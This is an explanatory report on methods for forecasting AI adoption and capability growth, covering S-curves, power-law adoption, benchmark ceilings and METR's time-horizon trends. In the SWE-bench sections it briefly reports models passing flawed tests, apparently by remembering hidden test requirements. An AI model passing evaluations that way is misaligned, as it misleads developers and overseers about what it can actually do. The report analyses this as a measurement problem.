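He tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a given category that begins with a given letter. Players normally score only if nobody else gives the same answer, but in his main tests, players with the same answer shared the point. Six small language models played 25 rounds, and a seventh judged the answers. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time at its best setting, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5, so a lone player would choose Llama. But as the number of players grew towards 15, most of them did better with Phi-3.5. When players made the answers more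 random, Phi-3.5 produced many different valid ones, while much of Llama's extra variety was mistakes. For every pair of models, both kept some users once there were enough players.

Raghavan found a similar pattern when four image generators competed to match the icons of 30 phone apps. The generator whose icons matched most closely on average did not replace the others.

Raghavan's model supports coexistence only where unusual answers are useful, as in advertising, design and fiction. Someone who wants a correct tax return gains nothing from an unusual answer. The model also leaves out prices and the cost of switching, so we can't use it to predict what share a particular company will keep.

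An old system can also come back. Wang and colleagues describe how compact discs almost wiped out vinyl records, which then regained a small market when digital music replaced the discs. Americans bought more than 9.2 million vinyl records in 2014, 52% more than the year before. Vinyl recovered because it competed less closely with downloads and streaming than with compact discs, which were also physical objects. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's procedure, a declining system never recovers.

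If a forecaster expects a new system to stop at a maximum share F, then ln(f/(F − f)) follows a straight line over time, instead of ln(f/(1 − f)). The table shows how the forecast depends on F for the earlier example, in which a system grew from 5% to 10% of users in six months.

| Maximum share | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 69% |
| 40% | 26% | 36% |

The early data say almost nothing about F, so the ceiling problem has returned.

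### When early growth follows a power law

Both the Fisher-Pry and Lotka-Volterra models predict that a successful newcomer will grow exponentially at first. Jin, Song and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, using data on products and ideas that tend to replace one another. Their main dataset recorded which phones 3.6 million customers of a northern European network used each day from 2006 to 2014.

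They found that early growth usually followed a power law, in which the number of adopters is proportional to a power of the time since launch:

I(t) = I(1) t^η

Here I(t) is the number of people who have adopted the product by time t, and η is a constant for each product. If η is 1.5, the number of adopters grows 2.8-fold whenever the product's age doubles. The first such increase after month one takes one month, the next takes two, and the one after that takes four. Under exponential growth, each would take one month.

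| What people adopted | Number studied | Early period | Cases in which a power law fitted best | Cases with a very close power-law fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone models | 885 | 180 days | 98.6% | 27% |
| Car models | 126 | 4 months | 83.5% | 29% |
| Apple smartphone apps | 2,672 | 7 days | 79.6% | 38% |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 | 18 years | 74.1% | 27% |

The researchers compared the power law with exponential and logistic curves. A "very close" fit means an R-squared above 0.99. The exponents varied by product, and most were not whole numbers. The groups the researchers examined most closely had exponents of about 1.5, 1.8 and 2.

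#### Why growth slows so early

To explain the pattern, Jin, Song and colleagues looked at how people switched phones. The probability of switching to a particular model was proportional to the number of people already using it, as in a logistic curve. But it was also inversely proportional to the time since the model's release. New phones came out at a steady rate, so a model that had been on sale for twice as long faced twice as many newer alternatives. Adding the users who leave gives:

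dN/dt = ηN/t − N/τ

N is the number of current users, and τ is the average time before they move on. The solution is:

N(t) = h t^η exp(−t/τ)

where h depends on the initial excitement about the product. While the product is new, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the growth is a power law. Growth per user is then η/t, which falls because the product is getting older, even if it has hardly begun to fill its market. In a logistic curve, by contrast, growth slows only because the niche is filling.

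#### What this does to a Fisher-Pry forecast

Suppose a new AI model's share of users follows a power law with η = 1.5, reaching 1% after two months and 2.8% after four. A Fisher-Pry line through these points gives 67% after a year, but the power law gives only 15%. Users leaving would make the true figure lower still.

Fisher and Pry could reply that their warning already excludes this forecast, because the forecast starts from a share of only 1%. They also studied how whole technologies replace each other, as when synthetic fibres replaced natural ones, rather than how individual products do. A single phone model may follow a power law while smartphones as a group replace older phones along a logistic curve. By the same reasoning, the power law is more relevant to a single version of an AI model than to its maker's total sales, which continue across versions.

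The evidence for power laws is also much stronger for phones than for anything else in the study. The phone data have 180 daily values per model, but the early period has only four monthly values for cars and seven daily values for apps. Many curves fit so few points well. The phone and car figures are also running totals, which almost any smooth rising curve fits well.

The researchers checked that their method could recognise other kinds of growth. It correctly identified 499 of 500 simulated logistic curves, and it selected exponential growth for 89% of 168 flu outbreaks. The method is therefore unlikely to find power laws regardless of the data, although neither test reproduces the short series for cars.

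The study includes no AI models, so they may not follow the same rule. But the mechanism seems plausible for them, because they too face a constant stream of newer rivals. A forecaster with daily usage figures can check by plotting the logarithm of a model's use against time and against the logarithm of time. Exponential growth gives a straight line on the first plot, and a power law gives one on the second.

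A forecaster who uses the equation for phones should expect the number of users to peak at time ητ and then fall, whereas a Fisher-Pry curve never declines. If η is 1.5 and users stay for four months on average, a model has the most users six months after its release, however small its market share is by then.

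## Forecasting scores on tests with a fixed maximum

A new AI system wins customers partly by performing better than its rivals, and developers usually report performance as a benchmark score. These scores often follow an S-curve, with a ceiling that seems to be 100%. Competition for a niche can't explain the shape, because solved tasks don't produce more solved tasks.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

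The explanation comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as a way of estimating the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from a record of who answered what correctly. A common version, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to AI systems, gives the probability of solving a task as:

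p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty solves the task half the time. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

If ability rises by the same amount v every year, then θ = θ₀ + vt, and the formula becomes a logistic curve in time. Its growth rate is r = av, and its midpoint comes when ability reaches the task's difficulty. The curve flattens near the maximum score even though ability keeps rising at the same rate.

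*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a whole benchmark's score. The table shows two hypothetical benchmarks with difficulties of 2 and 6, both with a = 1, as ability rises by 2 a year.

| Year | Ability | Score on easier test | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 50% |
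| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

In the last year, the same improvement in ability raises the score on the easier test by less than 2 percentage points and the score on the harder test by 38. The easier test's score flattens because the system can already solve nearly all the tasks on it.

A real benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties, and its score curve is the average of the curves for each task. A wide spread of difficulties makes the S-curve more gradual. If half the tasks are easy and the other half very hard, the score can level off near 50% and then climb again, so a forecaster could mistake the plateau for a ceiling.

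Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates in the fit, yet the estimated ability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though scores on individual benchmarks flattened within years or even months. Epoch AI later compared four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of them and stayed steady on the fourth. The three that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, so the finding may not extend to other work.

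*Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that ability in item-response theory is a hidden quantity defined by the chosen formula, not an observed success rate. A researcher could stretch the ability scale and adjust the formula to predict exactly the same scores, but a steady rise in ability might then look like an acceleration or a slowdown. The straight-line trend in ability therefore depends on the logistic assumption. Whatever the scale, though, newer models keep gaining on hard tests after scores on easy ones have flattened.

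A single number also doesn't fully describe a model. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that this approach uses whole benchmarks, whereas item-response theory usually uses single questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the results.

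### Is a plateau a ceiling?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from stagnation. On a saturated benchmark, the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the test's maximum. On a stagnant one, the scores are just as close but well below the maximum, and a better method could start them rising again.

To measure this, they define a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading scores converge. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

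The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. When calculating the error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%. The index is 0.86 (high saturation) with the square root, but 0.05 (low) with all 400 questions. When the researchers used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed.

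The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to examine the tasks that the best models still fail.

### Turning scores into a date

The forecaster first sets a floor and a ceiling for the score. On a test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, the score from guessing alone. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is about 90%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a version of item-response theory with a third parameter for each task, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) uses such a parameter for the success rate from guessing. With a guessing rate of 25%, a system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%.

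With floor g and top m, the score follows:

S(t) = g + (m − g) / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

The logit of the rescaled score is ln((S − g)/(m − S)), which rises in a straight line with slope r. The forecaster plots this for each record score, fits the line and extends it. The date at which the record reaches a target score S* is:

t = t0 + (1/r) ln((S* − g)/(m − S*))

Suppose a test has a floor of 25% and a top of 90%, and the record rises from 40% in January to 60% in July. The logit, calculated with those limits, rises from −1.20 to 0.15, or 0.23 a month, so the record should reach 80% about seven months after July. A forecaster who wrongly used 0% and 100% as the limits would get almost the same date, because the two mistakes nearly cancel out. But that forecaster would also predict that the record will reach 95% 19 months after July, although it can never exceed 90%.

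The scores used to fit the curve should all come from the same version of the test, with the same tools and time limits, and some should fall on the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues warn that when nearly every model scores close to zero, the fit tends to make the test look harder than it is.

### SWE-bench and the top of the scale

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI system has to repair a reported fault, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

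They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left out, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

If no system can solve those 82 problems and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is 418/500, or 84%. In that case, the record of 80.9% was 97% of the maximum, and the plateau came mostly from flaws in the test. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, which would put the maximum at 90% to 95%.

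Scores then passed 84% without levelling off. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview the same month. A system that scores 93.9% on all 500 problems must pass at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones.

Contamination could explain this. The problems and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that rejects every other correct repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included an option that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't explicitly call for.

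A forecaster in February 2026 would have been wrong with either top. Extending the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% with a top of 100% puts the record at 90% in about March 2027, almost a year late. With a top of 84%, the forecast never reaches 90%. Changes in method can also move the scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems, and their scores improved significantly.

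OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the record on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). If no system could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be between 66% and 73%, below the 80.3% that models had already reached.

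Some flaws make a task easier instead of impossible. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. Counting those tasks as passable raises the maximum score to about 75%, still below 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with other flaws, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The software company Morph reports that Scale, which runs the benchmark, released a validated version with 642 tasks in September 2026. Scores on the validated version belong in a new series.

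The share of sound tasks is a rough guide to where honest progress will flatten, but scores can exceed it. A careful forecaster would publish two dates, one calculated with that share as the maximum score and the other with 100%.

### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made dated forecasts that it is now possible to check. Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date. Elo is a rating system from chess. Here the ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The researchers then fitted an S-curve that converts a model's rating into its benchmark score:

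Elo = A + Bt

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(Elo − E₅₀)))

E₅₀ is the rating at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in time with r = kB, so the forecast has the same shape as a curve fitted directly to dates. The advantage is that the second step can use every model with a rating and a score, including those that never set a record.

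Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods using 38 older models and six benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the scores of the best later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. PC-1 is a weighted combination of scores on several benchmarks.

| Starting from | Straight to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
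| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

They chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from the date and then its score from that rating, because almost every leading model had a public rating. They tested the methods over short periods, some only two months long, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, which tests cybersecurity; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks and where a score of 1 matches a human expert. For the first two, the researchers made one forecast for models in a simple set-up and another for models with the best tools and instructions available.

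| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Target and forecast date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The target dates for SWE-bench and Cybench assume the best set-up. The range for RE-Bench spans almost eight years, which makes that forecast nearly useless for planning.

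The clearest check is SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast from February 2025 was very good for how early it was made. It predicted a record of 87% in January 2026, about 6 points above the actual record of 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 had set in November. The record passed 90% in April, one month later than predicted.

The forecast for simple set-ups was too low. Epoch AI mentions a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on a leaderboard where models work with little more than a command line. That is already above the 54% forecast for January, although the set-up wasn't identical. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for recent models' ability to improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

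Pimpale and colleagues accurately forecast the score on SWE-bench, but much of that score may come from contamination, so it doesn't confirm a forecast of programming ability. They assumed a maximum score of 100%, while the OpenAI audit suggests that a model without inside knowledge of the test would have stopped near 84%.

### Two hindcasts

A hindcast applies a forecasting method to past data as if the outcome were still unknown. A simple example uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July.

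With a floor of zero, a maximum of 100% and a starting date of 25 March, the logit rises from −5.29 to −0.84 in 121 days. At that rate, it would reach 0.67, a score of 66%, another 41 days later, on 3 September. The foundation published a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that day.

That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The foundation treats this score as the like-for-like result. The same model scored 99.9% on a second harness, which has features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The fitted line doesn't reach that score until February 2027, so the hindcast is almost right for the standard harness but more than five months late for the second.

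FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. The record reached a reported 48% in May 2026. The logit of the score therefore rose from −2.94 to −0.08 in ten months, and extending the line at the same rate gives 1.07, or 74%, in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

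A fit through two points can't test whether the growth is logistic. Once the forecaster fixes the floor and the top, only r and t0 remain, and some logistic curve passes exactly through any two scores. Other curves do so too, and only the third score can tell them apart:

| Curve through the first two scores | ARC-AGI-3, 3 September | FrontierMath Tier 4, September |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 66% | 74% |
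| Gompertz | 48% | 66% |
| Straight line | 40% | 65% |
| Exponential | 121% | 119% |
| Actual score | 62.7% | 97.6% |

No score can exceed 100%, which rules out the exponential. Of the other three curves, the logistic comes closest in both cases, but this is weak evidence because anyone who picks the benchmark and the dates after seeing the results can find a pair of scores that makes the method look good.

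#### A changed set of problems

Another difficulty with the FrontierMath comparison is that the test changed between May and September. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems on 12 June and removed another 7, leaving 43. If no model could get credit for those 19 flawed problems, the highest possible score on the old test was 62%, and the best model, which scored 48%, was already solving 77% of the sound problems.

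Refitting the curve to the two old scores with a maximum of 62% changes the September forecast to 94% of the sound problems, close to the actual 97.6%. A forecaster could have done almost as well in May. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. That leaves a maximum of about 67%, which gives a forecast of 91%.

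Most of the forecast error therefore seems to come from a wrong maximum for the curve, not from a sudden jump in ability. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* supports this, reporting that the correction raised all scores and left the rankings much the same. But the refit still uses only two data points and assumes that the flawed problems were impossible to get right.

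Other differences also make the scores harder to compare. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with, which could have raised later scores. The test is also so small that one more mistake would have lowered the 97.6% score to 95%. Two of its 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. OpenAI, whose model set the record, paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

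The better remedy is to retest the older models on the corrected problems and fit the curve only to those scores. Epoch AI has done this for a selection of notable models.

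## Forecasting abilities that have no fixed maximum

Researchers need a measure with no maximum to track progress after scores on a fixed test have flattened. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation, introduced it in March 2025 and then applied it to successive generations of leading models.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

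In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each of those tasks. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, separately for each model:

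p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, β is the steepness of the decline, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86 completes 80% of twelve-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

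This is the item-response formula again, with ln h as the system's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found such growth across 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The time horizon doubled every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

### Why this is a harder test for S-curves

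A time horizon has no known maximum, so a forecaster would have to estimate its ceiling from early data, which rarely determine it. There may be no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete at least half of all tasks, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. The time horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially before such a system arrived.

A bend in the time horizon would also be better evidence than a bend in a score that ability itself was rising more slowly, provided the test still contained enough tasks the best models couldn't do.

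Long-range forecasts depend far more on the growth rate than on any one model's exact time horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, takes eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon was only half as long, one more doubling is needed and the date moves back about seven months, whereas if the doubling time is twice as long, the date moves back 4.8 years.

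### What METR said about logistic fits

Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. They decided against a logistic curve because its early part looks like an exponential. They wrote that if growth shows no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

A logistic curve with a very high ceiling can match an exponential as closely as one likes, so it can't fit worse than the exponential if the forecaster measures the error in the same way. METR therefore isn't quite right to call the logistic curve a poor fit in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its measurements. METR's other reason, that small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings), is sounder.

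### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's logistic curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's values for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the fastest growth was already over. They also wrote that METR had fitted a logistic curve itself and put the midpoint far in the future, but the revised edition of METR's paper gives no date for the midpoint.

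Their paper gives the date of the curve's midpoint but not its ceiling, which is twice its height at the midpoint. METR had measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 109. The fitted curve is typically off by only about five minutes, so it must pass through roughly 100 minutes at the midpoint in early June. The ceiling is therefore a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, had already reached more than 80% of that.

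#### Minutes or logarithms

The low ceiling comes largely from how Ge and colleagues measured the error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR had used logarithms. In their fit, a 20% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% error for GPT-4, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon is 32 times as long and the errors are squared.

The last column of the table shows a logistic curve close to Ge and colleagues' fit, with their midpoint, a ceiling of 210 minutes and a growth rate of 3.1 per year.

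| Model | Release | METR's estimate (minutes) | Logistic curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 62 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 132 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 169 |

The logistic curve is 26 times too low for GPT-4, but this error counts no more in the fit than a 3% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would. The curve also shows a slowdown that is not in METR's estimates, which tripled in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tripled again in the nine months to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve grows sixfold over the first period and less than threefold over the second.

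Logarithms suit these data better because METR's margins of error have historically been about a factor of two in either direction for both long and short horizons.

#### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their view, models first improved because developers trained them on more data and made them larger, until the cost became prohibitive. Developers then began training models to reason step by step before answering, starting with o1 in late 2024, and this second technology kept growth going. They model the time horizon as a product:

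h = γ₁ b(d) (1 + γ₂ r(d))

In this equation, d is the release date, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability. Both b and r follow logistic curves, and r is included only for models that use reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

They tried the same model with exponential curves for b and r, and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces. The table gives the errors for all 15 models. The last column is the square root of the one before it and gives the size of a typical error.

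| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The table mostly favors curves fitted to minimize squared error in minutes, so the logistic curves' lead is less clear than it looks. Only the single logistic curve was fitted that way. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The last row shows how much this difference matters. With γ₂ close to zero, the exponential two-part model becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so it should do at least as well if both were fitted and judged by the same measure, yet its error in the table is eight times as large.

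Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because it uses different measures, note that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and say that multiplying the two abilities together is an assumption that needs substantial work to validate. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to replace those forecasts. A later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer title but the same modest aim.

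### The models that came next

METR published the first measurement above the ceiling in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the task suite used in the preprint, but the preprint's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5.

That is about 40% above the ceiling, but it doesn't rule the ceiling out, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. It does show that the earlier data barely constrained the ceiling. In a rough refit that adds this one model and still minimizes squared error in minutes, ceilings from about 400 minutes upwards fit almost equally well, and so does an exponential with no ceiling.

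Later measurements come from a different suite. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models, by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5. A chart that combined old values for early models with new values for late ones would therefore show more growth than the old suite alone.

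The table compares the later models with the ceiling of about 210 minutes. The last column shows each new-suite value divided by 1.55, the largest upward shift among the recent models that METR measured on both suites.

| Model | Task suite | Time horizon (minutes) | Divided by 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 289 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 719 | 464 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | New | 431 | 278 |
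| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | New | 960 or more | 620 or more |

The values for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, come from a note by METR (2026) on its modelling choices. They include a correction for an error that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%. The third row excludes METR's public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few of them. Even without them, and after the correction for the change of suite, the model's value is above the ceiling.

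These results refute a ceiling of three and a half hours, but growth could still slow some day if there is a higher ceiling that models haven't yet reached.

METR's long-run exponential also forecast poorly. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about 230 minutes for February 2026, half the corrected value for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's faster trend for models released since 2024, a doubling every 89 days on the new suite, came closer. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on that suite, it gives about 570 minutes, compared with the measured 719.

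The two-part model is harder to judge. According to Ge and colleagues, its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. In the model, reasoning is half complete in June 2026, so completing it can at most double the time horizon from then. METR's long-run trend, again starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives about 350 minutes for that month. If base ability has almost levelled off by then, the model's ceiling is at most about 700 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded this on the new suite, but perhaps not on the old one.

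#### When the test runs out of long tasks

Further measurements may not resolve the dispute, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) described the new suite in February as "now nearly saturated". When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to forecast when AI could do a skilled worker's week or year of work, but leaves out any model above METR's 16-hour limit.

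An unbounded measure can therefore still have a practical maximum. If METR kept adding stronger models to the same chart, the estimates for those models could cluster somewhere past 16 hours. A logistic curve fitted to them would then level off because the test lacks longer tasks, even if AI abilities were still growing. The forecasts from the two-part model and the exponential diverge in the second half of 2026, when the test's tasks are already too easy for leading models and their results can't be used to determine which forecast is right.

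### One S-curve after another

The two-part model's ceiling was wrong, but the model raises the possibility that steady exponential growth consists of successive S-curves, in which each technology levels off and a new one takes over.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version. They multiply k logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced, at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

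x is time, σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and α is at least 2. Before the first midpoint, every factor grows roughly like exp(x), so the product grows like exp(kx). Each time x passes a midpoint, one factor levels off. After the last midpoint, the product stays between 1/4 and 1.

Growth therefore slows well before the end. With three curves whose midpoints are at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3.0 at time 0, 2.5 at the first midpoint, 1.5 at the second and 0.5 at the third. On a logarithmic chart, the line flattens throughout.

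METR's chart bends upwards, with a doubling time on the old suite of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but 109 days for models released since 2024. The theorem can't produce such a speed-up, because it treats every technology as present and growing from the start. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can, because it adds 1 to the reasoning term. The resulting factor stays near 1 until the new technology arrives and then climbs to 1 + γ₂, so growth speeds up for a while before it slows.

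If new technologies keep arriving, growth in the time horizon need not slow. Suppose that every two years a new technology appears, follows an S-curve and eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. The time horizon then grows about 3.2-fold a year in the long run, close to the 3.4-fold a year implied by METR's 207-day doubling time. A forecaster who studied only the current technology could correctly predict its plateau and still badly underestimate the future time horizon.

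The airspeed record illustrates both points. In 1939 a German propeller plane, the Messerschmitt Me 209, reached 755 km/h. Propeller planes with piston engines were close to their limit and have become only about 13% faster since. But a jet, the Gloster Meteor, reached 975 km/h in 1945, and another, the Lockheed SR-71, reached 3,530 km/h in 1976. A ceiling fitted to the record in 1939 would have been about right for propeller planes but almost five times too low for aircraft in general. Jet speeds then levelled off too, and the SR-71's record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for a faster jet.

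In AI, both sides of the debate think that training models to reason and act helped drive the recent growth. Kwa and colleagues say this training could have been a one-time boost, after which the growth rate would fall back, but they think it is more likely to speed up the trend. Ge and colleagues say that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough of the same size will follow, and that forecasters can judge this only from knowledge of the field. A curve fitted to past time horizons contains no information about technologies not yet invented.

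### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to test how well each one predicts later models' results. Epoch AI did this in its study of whether progress had sped up, using expanding-window testing. The forecaster fits each curve to an early stretch of the data, predicts the later results and records the errors, then adds the next data point to the stretch and repeats the process until no data remain. For METR's time horizons, the first stretch ended in January 2024. Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each stretch.

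It tested eight curves on four measures of ability: its own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming. On the logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially.

| Candidate curves | Can growth slow down? |
|---|---|
| One straight line | No |
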